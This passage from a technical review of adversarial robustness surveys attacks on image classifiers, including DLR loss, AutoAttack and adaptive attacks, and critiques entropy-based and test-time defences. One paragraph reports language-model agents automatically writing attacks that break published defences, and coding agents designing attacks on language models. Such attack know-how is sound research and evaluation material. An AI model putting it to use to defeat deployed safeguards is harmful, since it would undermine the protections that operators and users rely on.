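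For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is $(1-2)/(2-0) = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives $(10-20)/(20-0)$, which is still $-0.5$. Under cross-entropy, the same scaling reduces the weight on the true class's gradient, $1 - p_y$, from 0.335 to about 0.00005. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would be $-1$ for every correctly classified input and have no gradient. The targeted version replaces the rival logit in the numerator with that of the chosen wrong class, and the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

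*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives results for 49 defended models that use no randomness. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the paper's ensemble of attacks, was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks from that study, attacked with perturbations of about 8/255. One uses ordinary adversarial training, one uses a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, and one uses k-Winners-Take-All.

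| Attack | Adversarial training | Pang and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected when robustness is real. On the second network, changing the attack's loss lowers accuracy from 89.48% to zero. On the third, Square lowers accuracy more than any gradient-based attack and FAB finds no adversarial examples, because rescaling the logits can't remove jumps in the loss surface.

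Black-box attacks can also outperform gradient attacks by small margins when gradient masking is mild or absent. An adversarially trained MNIST network kept 88.56% accuracy under Square and 90.57% under both versions of Auto-PGD. A gap that small shows that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but not that the defence is broken.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Even AutoAttack left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, whereas an attack tailored to the defence left a similar network with only 0.16%. To close such gaps, the designer of an adaptive attack starts from the finished defence and examines why standard attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker use everything known about the defence, with no limits beyond the threat model.

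By 2020 most researchers proposing defences ran some kind of adaptive attack, but often a poor one. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and got around every one. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues read the papers and code, worked out which parts of each defence mattered, and used existing techniques to build attacks that were usually simpler than those the designers had tried.

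The Odds are Odd, one of the 13 defences, tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how far the logits moved. It reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produces unusually confident mistakes, while attacks that minimise the perturbation stop so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label, which makes both easy to detect. They therefore used PGD to make the adversarial example's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. Averaging over the noise while matching the logits reduced detection to zero.

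PGD had failed here because its objective did not include the detector, so even a perfect optimiser could have produced examples that the defence detected. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. For a penalty defence with no detector, the logit gap already meets this requirement. Adapting the attack then mostly means choosing the step size, starting points and logit scaling, and smoothing the gradient if the loss surface is bumpy.

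No single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Automated attacks and newer benchmarks

Language models have since automated part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) collects 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language-model agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that cuts accuracy to less than half its clean value. The paper's agent worked in stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. It never found a proper fix for masked gradients.

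The later conference version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reported higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Those models are more than a year old and newer ones are much better at programming, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents designed new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models. For image defences, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best approach has usually been for a person to write code that runs a gradient-based search that needs little compute. Agents are starting to take over writing that code.

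Researchers have also questioned whether one budget and one fixed set of attacks are enough. RobustBench still ranks defences by AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead measure accuracy at every budget, using groups of attacks that each look for the smallest successful perturbation. They chose the groups on one set of models and tested them on 13 others. The groups matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and on 12 under $\ell_2$ with only 4,000 queries per image. Moving away from the standard $\ell_2$ budget shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking, so a penalty tuned at one budget may look much better there than at another.

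### Why passing is not proof

Only a certified bound can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. To compute one, the researcher replaces the worst-case problem with an easier one whose answer is at least as pessimistic. If the network still classifies an image correctly in the easier problem, no permitted perturbation can change the predicted label.

Certified bounds and attacks together can sometimes confine a network's true accuracy under attack to a narrow range. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* includes an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. At a budget of 0.3, the proof guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy and AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points.

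Such close agreement is unusual. In 2020, provable defences still lagged behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. The proofs also depend on software that can have bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that found some in three established neural network verifiers.

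## Training the classifier to be more certain

Cubuk and colleagues proposed their entropy penalty to remove near-ties between the top two logits. They based it on a pattern in how often attacks succeed at small budgets.

### Near-ties and the power law

Their argument starts from adversarial error, which they define as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. At small attack budgets $\epsilon$, this error grew as a power law, $A\epsilon^B$, and for FGSM and PGD the exponent $B$ was always between 0.9 and 1.3. This held for ImageNet classifiers, randomly generated MNIST networks, a linear model, adversarially trained networks, and even a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which could only memorise its training set.

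With an exponent near 1, halving the perturbation budget only about halves the error. At a budget of 0.2/255, a fifth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, every ImageNet model tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy.

To explain why such different networks behave alike, Cubuk and colleagues treated the logits as independent random draws from one distribution. If $\Delta_{1j}$ is the gap between the highest logit and the $j$-th highest, its probability density near zero is then

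$$P(\Delta_{1j}) \approx C\,\Delta_{1j}^{\,j-2}$$

For the second-ranked class the exponent is zero, so the density of gaps is flat near zero, and the share of inputs with a gap below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold. If the largest gap an attack can close is proportional to its budget, the error is also proportional to the budget. For lower-ranked classes the density falls to zero at a gap of zero, so they account for few errors at small budgets.

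The logits of a trained network are not independent, but the measured gaps between the top two logits closely matched the prediction. Training seems to raise the winning logit on most inputs without removing the near-ties. Cubuk and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are common because near-ties are common, regardless of the network's depth or the number of pixels. But this conclusion leaves out how quickly an attacker can close the gap, which their derivation treats as fixed for each network.

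### The entropy penalty and its origin

The new loss is

$$L = -\log p_y - \lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where the second term is the prediction entropy multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With two classes and a logit gap of $m$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the gap is $-m\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the leading class. The push towards a wider gap is therefore zero at an exact tie, strongest at a gap of about 1.5, and weak again once the classifier is confident. So the penalty does little for the very closest calls, and the cross-entropy term has to separate them.

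The penalty can also reinforce mistakes, since it ignores the true label. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the second class is correct, and $\lambda$ is 4.5. The total loss is 5.15, and doubling the logits lowers it to 4.13, even though the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. A gradient step on these logits would raise the wrong class's logit about five times as much as the correct one's. If confidence in the wrong class keeps growing, the total loss eventually rises, because cross-entropy grows without limit while entropy can't fall below zero.

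The penalty ignores labels because it was designed for semi-supervised learning, where most of the training data has none. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) credits the idea to Grandvalet and Bengio in 2004. Cubuk and colleagues cite a later use by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. The main penalty in that paper is on how much the output probabilities change under the small perturbation that changes them most. Adding entropy minimisation gave Miyato and colleagues the best semi-supervised results of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

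The two penalties are worth using together. *Co-Regularized Adversarial Learning for Multi-Domain Text Classification* (2022) explains that a network that only minimises entropy on unlabelled data may change its prediction abruptly close to a data point, and that virtual adversarial training smooths out those changes. In terms of the distance to the boundary, entropy minimisation widens the gap and the smoothness penalty limits how fast an attacker can close it. Cubuk and colleagues used entropy minimisation without the smoothness penalty.

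### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Cubuk and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4.5 and trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network with $\lambda$ at 3.0. The penalty improved accuracy under white-box attack in each case. The fully connected network lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 network stayed at 94%.

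Most of these tests used a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network ranks last:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{\text{least likely}})\big)$$

The researchers ran PGD only on the fully connected MNIST network. The least-likely-class attack is a strange choice for this defence, because the argument for the penalty concerns the second-ranked class. The attack is also weak at small budgets. In their measurements, its error grew as a power of the budget, with an exponent of 1.8 to 2.5, so it falls much faster than the error from FGSM as the budget shrinks.

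Cubuk and colleagues then checked whether the gaps between logits had widened. On the fully connected MNIST network, the gaps had shifted to larger values and small gaps were rarer, but the distributions near zero followed power laws with the same exponents as before. They interpreted this as the penalty working as intended. But multiplying all the logits by a constant would also make small gaps rarer and leave the exponents unchanged, without removing any adversarial examples. The researchers would have needed to measure the logit gradients as well to tell the two explanations apart.

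The black-box results make rescaling look more likely. Cubuk and colleagues report that the penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks, which is why they began searching for more robust architectures. If the penalty had moved the decision boundaries well away from the images, adversarial examples from other models should also have failed more often. Masking would produce a gain that appears only when the attacker uses the network's own gradients. Their paper cites earlier evidence that defences which help only at small perturbation budgets tend to mask gradients and fail against black-box attacks.

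This isn't proof, because transfer attacks are an imprecise test and could miss a small real gain. The researchers also didn't report black-box attacks beating white-box ones, which would have been a much clearer sign of masking. A white-box attack on the logits would have been a better test, but their results for the penalty don't include one.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation also produces an extremely confident classifier, and Cubuk and colleagues say it may improve robustness for related reasons. By the time of their paper, researchers had already tested it against much stronger attacks.

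*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. A "teacher" network, trained at a high temperature $T$ (the number that divides its logits), labels each training image with its probabilities for every class, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. A second network of the same size learns from these soft labels at the same temperature and, once trained, runs at a temperature of 1.

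Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to carry extra information about how the classes resemble each other, producing a smoother model that generalises better around the training images. Distillation appeared very effective in their tests. An attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Some of the gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$, and Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothness.

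The distilled network's logits are about $T$ times larger than usual, which is a simpler explanation for its small gradients. With two classes, a logit gap of 70 makes the gradient of the softmax about $10^{-30}$, even if the logits change steeply with the input.

Besides adapting the original attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built new attacks that use the logits directly. The best-known version, usually called the C&W attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$ by minimising

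$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The second term falls as the target's logit rises above the others. The attacker searches for a suitable weight $c$, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others.

Carlini and Wagner retrained distilled networks at $T = 100$ and attacked them under three measures of distance. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

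| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST but slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances to adversarial examples by more than 75%. Still, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance on CIFAR-10 after distillation was 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255. An attacker who accepts any wrong class needs an even smaller perturbation.

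They also varied the temperature on MNIST. In the original work, raising it from 1 to 5 and then to 100 had cut an older attack's success rate from 91% to 24% and then 0.5%. Under the new $\ell_2$ attack, temperature was uncorrelated with the average distance to the adversarial examples ($-0.05$), so higher temperatures had only made the older attack fail more often.

Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled a distilled one, provided that the attacker made them strong enough. Transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks reached nearly 100% once $\kappa$ was about 20, while transfer to a distilled network required a $\kappa$ of 40. An attacker who had tried only the weaker examples might have concluded that distillation blocks transfer, which is another reason to treat a failed black-box attack as weak evidence that a defence works.

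FGSM also failed on distilled networks, but vanishing gradients do not explain this, because dividing the logits by $T$ first did not make the attack work. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so distillation may also change the loss surface in some other way. Stronger attacks still succeeded, and *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

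The same effect has since reappeared without a teacher network. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ordinary classifiers at various temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 0% for a network trained at a temperature of 1, 0.56% at 10, 91.09% at 30 and 94.29% at 100. Although the network at 100 was trained without adversarial examples, its accuracy under attack was less than a point below its clean accuracy and 20 points above that of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

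Under a C&W attack, accuracy at a temperature of 100 was 37.32%. This figure probably greatly overstates the network's robustness, because the same attack left 19.19% accuracy on the ordinary network, which PGD had reduced to zero. Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to high temperatures placing an image's features at similar distances from all the wrong classes, so that an untargeted attack has no obvious direction to follow. They acknowledge that the defence fails against targeted attacks but still describe it as robust to untargeted ones. This distinction doesn't help a defender, because an attacker who wants any mistake can run a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and needs only one to succeed.

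### Guided complement entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, also wanted a wide gap between the true class and the other classes, but their loss uses the label. It raises the probability of the true class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. It replaces cross-entropy and adds almost no computation to training.

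Let $q_j = p_j/(1-p_y)$ be the share of the remaining probability that goes to wrong class $j$. The loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = p_y^{\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{\log(C-1)} \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \log q_j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The sum is the negative entropy of the wrong classes, and dividing by $\log(C-1)$ keeps it between $-1$ and 0. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reverse its purpose and contradicts the range that Chen and colleagues give.) The loss reaches its minimum of $-1$ when the true class has all the probability and the tiny remainder is evenly spread.

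The factor $p_y^{\alpha}$, called the "guide", makes the loss keep falling as the true class's probability $p_y$ rises. Without it, the loss would be equally low for any output that spreads probability evenly over the wrong classes, even one that gives the true class almost no probability. The guide also weakens the pressure to even out the wrong classes while the network is still unsure of the true class. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/3 in their robustness tests.

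In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the first class correct, the top two logits are 1 apart. Splitting the remaining probability equally between the two wrong classes gives each 0.167 and widens the gap to 1.38, without changing the true class's probability. Prediction entropy rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.87, so a wider gap doesn't always come with lower entropy.

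Clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.99% to 7.18%. The next table shows accuracy under the main white-box attacks, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 (about 10/255) on CIFAR-10, except for the C&W attack, which has no fixed budget. BIM is PGD without the random start, and the momentum attack carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Attack | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, guided | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, guided |
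|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.99% | 47.21% | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.01% | 33.45% | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| Momentum, 40 steps | 0.01% | 38.78% | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 2.22% | 0.0% | 5.91% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Chen and colleagues present the method as a defence that adds no extra procedure to training, but PGD removes most of the gain. The classifier stays far more accurate under attacks that start from the original image than under PGD, which starts from a random point nearby. This suggests that the new loss makes the gradient misleading at the original image. The C&W result on MNIST also suggests a misleading gradient, because the attack failed on a quarter of the images despite having no limit on the perturbation. Combining the new loss with PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD only from 41.50% to 41.57% on CIFAR-10 at a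 perturbation size of 0.04.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest thing to an independent test of guided complement entropy, though it also proposes a competing loss. It compares guided complement entropy with cross-entropy on larger datasets at much smaller budgets. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.005 (just over 1/255), the guided network was 24.4% accurate under ten-step PGD and the cross-entropy network was 11.4% accurate. Part of this difference comes from a poor baseline, because the cross-entropy network was only 40.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 64.5% for the guided one. At a budget of 0.015, the guided network was 9.1% accurate under PGD and 11.5% accurate under the gradient-free SPSA attack, so its gradients were still useful to an attacker.

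On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the guided network did worse than the ordinary one at the smallest budget, with 8.9% against 11.3%, and about the same at a budget of 0.015. Li and colleagues suggest that the true class starts with less probability when there are many classes, so flattening the others opens only a small gap. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they copied the original figures instead of running new attacks. No one appears to have published an evaluation of guided complement entropy with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. At the budgets in the table, PGD had already cut accuracy to 2.22% on MNIST and 5.91% on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack could lower it only slightly further.

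## Minimising entropy at test time

Prediction entropy does not depend on the true label, so a defender can keep minimising it after training, on the test inputs themselves. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, turned this idea into a defence called Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation. Dent does not change training, so a defender can add it to an existing network, including an adversarially trained one. It builds on methods that adapt a network at test time to natural corruptions such as blur and noise.

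### How Dent works

Dent adjusts only the batch normalisation layers, which hold a small share of the network's parameters. Each of these layers subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. For each batch of test images, Dent re-estimates the means and variances and takes several gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the predictions. It classifies the batch with the adjusted network, then resets the parameters before the next batch. Dent can also blur the images, using the same entropy gradient to set the amount of blur.

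A stronger version, dent+, gives each image its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H\big(p^{(i)}\big) - H(\bar p)$$

where $p^{(i)}$ is the prediction for image $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch of $b$ images. The first term makes each prediction confident. The second favours batches whose predictions cover many classes, which discourages the network from confidently giving every image the same label.

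Wang and colleagues expect this to disrupt attacks by making the attacker's gradient "stale". PGD changes the image using a gradient computed on the current network, but Dent then adapts to the changed image, so a slightly different network classifies it. They also argue that lowering entropy moves predictions away from the decision boundary. In their view, this is not gradient masking, because the updates are deterministic, cause no numerical instability and help after a single step. But a stale gradient is still less useful to the attacker, and if adversarial examples remain, the effect on the evaluation is the same as with gradient masking.

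Wang and colleagues tested Dent on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows three of the adversarially trained networks they started from. One was trained with extra unlabelled images, one with the fast single-step method of Wong and Rice, and one with a method that enlarges the distance to the decision boundary.

| Static network | Accuracy under attack | With Dent, 30 steps | With dent+, 6 steps |
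|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Fast single-step training | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
| Larger boundary distance | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

Gains of more than 20 points would have put dent+ far ahead of every static defence of the time. Dent also seemed to help a network with no adversarial training. At the much smaller perturbation budget of 1.5/255, dent with ten steps and an adjustable blur raised the network's accuracy from 8.8% to 45.4%.

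Every prediction requires the extra computation. Ten steps took 25.9 times as many operations as the static network. At that rate, the 30 steps in the table would take about 75 times as many, and the six steps of dent+ about 16 times as many.

### Confidence in the wrong class

An attacker may already have pushed an image into the wrong class by the time Dent receives it. Dent could then reinforce the mistake, as the entropy penalty could in training.

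The gradient of the entropy shows why. A gradient step taken directly on the logits would change each $z_i$ in proportion to

$$p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

This quantity is always largest for the class that is already most probable, so the step can't change the prediction. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 again and the second class correct, a small step of size $\eta$ raises the first logit by about $0.28\eta$ and lowers the other two by about $0.14\eta$ each. There is no label at test time, so no cross-entropy loss can counteract this.

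Dent changes the logits only indirectly, through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can sometimes change a label. This seems most likely for images just across the decision boundary, and an attack that stops as soon as the label changes will produce many such images.

Wang and colleagues ran a test that fits this explanation, using AutoAttack on the static network and then submitting the resulting images to Dent. At 1.5/255, Dent raised accuracy on these images from 11.6% to 82.5% for a network without adversarial training. At 8/255, it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They concluded that moving last remained an advantage. However, AutoAttack is poorly suited to this test, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Once it has changed the label, it does not go on to increase the network's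 confidence in the wrong one, and when it fails on an image, it returns the original.

### A stronger attack on Dent

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested dent+ with an attack designed to cause confident mistakes. They ran PGD on the static network 14 times per image, for 100 steps each time. Five runs lowered the true class's logit relative to the highest other logit, and the other nine each targeted one wrong class. From the 14 results, they kept the image for which the network assigned the highest probability to a wrong class.

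They used seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. The table gives results for the same three networks as before. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across the new PGD attack and three related ones.

| Static network | Without dent+, AutoAttack | dent+, AutoAttack run on the defence | dent+, AutoAttack images from the static network | dent+, strongest new attack |
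|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Fast single-step training | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Larger boundary distance | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% |

Across the seven networks, dent+ scored between 0.6 points below and 2.4 points above the static version of each network. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the static and adapted networks faced different attacks.

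The PGD attack did not use Dent's updates. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that simulate the updates and look for images that fool all the resulting networks, but these worked about as well. So the attacker needed only an image far enough inside the wrong class, and could find one without an up-to-date gradient.

Dent+ did worse still when the attacker could choose the order of the images. Chen and colleagues sorted groups of up to 256 adversarial images by label before sending them in batches, and accuracy fell 2.5 to 7.7 points below that of the static networks. The batch term in the dent+ objective probably contributed, because it rewards predictions spread over all ten classes even when a batch contains only some of them. This attacker has more power than Wang and colleagues allowed for, but a service that accepts images from strangers may be unable to control their order.

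### Other defences that adapt at test time

Croce and colleagues list Dent but do not test it. They evaluate nine other defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure during classification, mostly on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Some adjust the network, while others "purify" the image before classifying it.

Croce and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence. If they could differentiate through the whole procedure, they ran Auto-PGD on it directly. If not, they approximated the backward pass, averaged over randomness, or built images on the static network and kept those with the highest loss, even if they had not changed that network's prediction.

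Five of the nine defences started from a network that was already robust. Four of these reduced its robustness, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth did not improve it. The other four started from networks with little or no robustness and reached 3.7% to 33.7% robustness under the new attacks, compared with 34.5% to 69.7% before them. Classification took 2 to 518 times as long as with the static network.

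Anti-Adversaries, one of the five defences, is a particularly clean test of the objection to Dent. It alters the image to increase the network's confidence in its own predicted label. Its reported accuracy under attack was 79.2%. Croce and colleagues attacked it with RayS, which needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. Raising the network's confidence had hidden the gradients useful to an attacker but left the network's decisions unchanged.

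### Raising entropy before lowering it

A later defence, REAL, tries to avoid reinforcing mistakes by first making the classifier less confident. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks' wrong predictions on adversarial images often have low entropy, whereas low-entropy predictions on clean images are usually correct. Across several attacks, the images with the highest classification loss tended to have the lowest prediction entropy.

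REAL alters the image and leaves the network fixed. Ma and colleagues mainly add it to SOAP, a purification defence that lowers an auxiliary loss requiring no labels. In the version with the best CIFAR-10 results, this loss measures how far the network's outputs disagree on transformed copies of the same image. The combined procedure has four steps:

1. If both the auxiliary loss and the entropy are below thresholds set on clean images, REAL leaves the image alone.
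2. Otherwise, it changes the image to lower the auxiliary loss and raise the entropy, which should pull a confident mistake back towards the decision boundary.
3. It then changes the image again to lower both.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to five rounds, stopping early if both quantities fall below their thresholds, or if the auxiliary loss does and the label has changed.

The weights on the entropy terms vary with the image. If $V$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, the weight is $0.25(1-V)^2$ when raising entropy and $0.25V^2$ when lowering it. Raising entropy therefore gets the most weight for confident predictions, and lowering it gets the most weight for uncertain ones.

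The check in step 1 does not fit well with the observation behind the method. If the network classifies an adversarial image confidently, the prediction already has low entropy, so only the auxiliary loss can flag the image. A clean image that the check wrongly flags may also get a new, incorrect label. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Attack | SOAP | SOAP with REAL |
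|---|---|---|
| None | 84.07% | 78.82% |
| FGSM | 51.02% | 58.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.42% | 62.43% |
| AutoAttack | 70.37% | 70.48% |
| Attack adapted to the purification | 3.60% | 18.70% |

The attacks in the first four rows did not account for the purification. FGSM does more damage than PGD or AutoAttack, which is a standard warning sign of masked gradients. For the last row, Ma and colleagues used the attack that Croce and colleagues built for SOAP. This attack averages gradients over the intermediate images that purification produces. It cut accuracy to 18.70%, far below the roughly 44% that a standard adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack.

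REAL raises SOAP's accuracy by 15 points under this attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that alternating between raising and lowering entropy makes the right gradient direction harder to find, and that the changing weights make the process harder to trace. Gradient masking would have the same effects, so some of the gain may be due to a weak attack. Ma and colleagues also tried another informed attack, which lowers the auxiliary loss and raises the entropy while trying to cause an error. Its success depended heavily on how much weight it gave to entropy.

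Ma and colleagues also added the entropy steps to ADP, a purification method based on a generative model, and reported at least 92.13% accuracy under every attack in a standard set. They did not report results for an attack adapted to the combination, although Croce and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of ADP alone to 33.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding REAL to SOAP raised the time per image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds.

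### Tuning CLIP's prompts

Recent work applies entropy minimisation to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so a defender can adapt it by adjusting only the prompts and keeping the model fixed. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) was designed to improve accuracy on clean images. It makes many altered copies, or views, of the image and keeps those whose predictions have low entropy. It then tunes the prompt to minimise the entropy of their average prediction.

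In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to adversarial images. They split the TPT objective into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p^{(i)}\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(i)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The second part measures how much the $n$ views' predictions differ from their average. If the original image is adversarial, it distorts the average, and minimising this part pulls the other views towards the mistake. R-TPT therefore minimises only the first part. For the final answer, it averages the predictions over all views, giving more weight to views whose image features resemble those of the others. An adversarial original's features usually differ from those of the other views, so its weight is close to zero.

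On eight datasets, R-TPT raised average accuracy under attack from 2.4% to 45.8% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and from 3.0% to 41.2% for a vision transformer. The attacks were seven-step PGD with a budget of 1 and 100-step PGD with a budget of 4, presumably on the 0–255 scale. On the aircraft dataset, every method, even undefended CLIP, scored the same with and without the attack, so those results probably contain an error. Without that dataset, the ResNet-50 average rises from 0.5% to 49.9%.

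Most of the improvement comes from averaging the views:

| Components used, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Entropy minimisation only | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain averaging only | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Weighted averaging only | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Weighted averaging and entropy minimisation | 53.7% | 45.8% |

Entropy minimisation adds 1.5 points to weighted averaging under attack and 2.1 points on clean images. Sheng and colleagues generated the adversarial images by attacking CLIP before adaptation. They argue that real attackers have the open-source model but don't know what defence is used with it. Under the usual white-box assumption, the attacker would know about the views and could look for a perturbation that works across them, much as earlier attackers averaged over a defence's randomness. The 45.8% figure therefore does not measure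 white-box robustness.

*SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) keeps R-TPT's entropy term but restores a version of the part R-TPT dropped. Each view's prediction must agree with a weighted average of the others. A view gets more weight if its prediction barely changes when the view is slightly altered and its features are close to those of other views.

Kim and Um aim to use fewer augmented views, since R-TPT with 63 views took 1.67 seconds per image in their tests, compared with 0.43 for plain CLIP. They found that cutting R-TPT to 15 views lowered its robustness by more than 10% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Sheng and colleagues had found a much smaller loss on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, where going from 64 views to 16 reduced accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 40.0%.

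## Label smoothing and entropy maximisation

Label smoothing and entropy maximisation penalise overconfident predictions, whereas Cubuk and colleagues' entropy penalty does the opposite. The versions proposed as defences are much stronger than those used to improve clean accuracy.

### Two penalties on confidence

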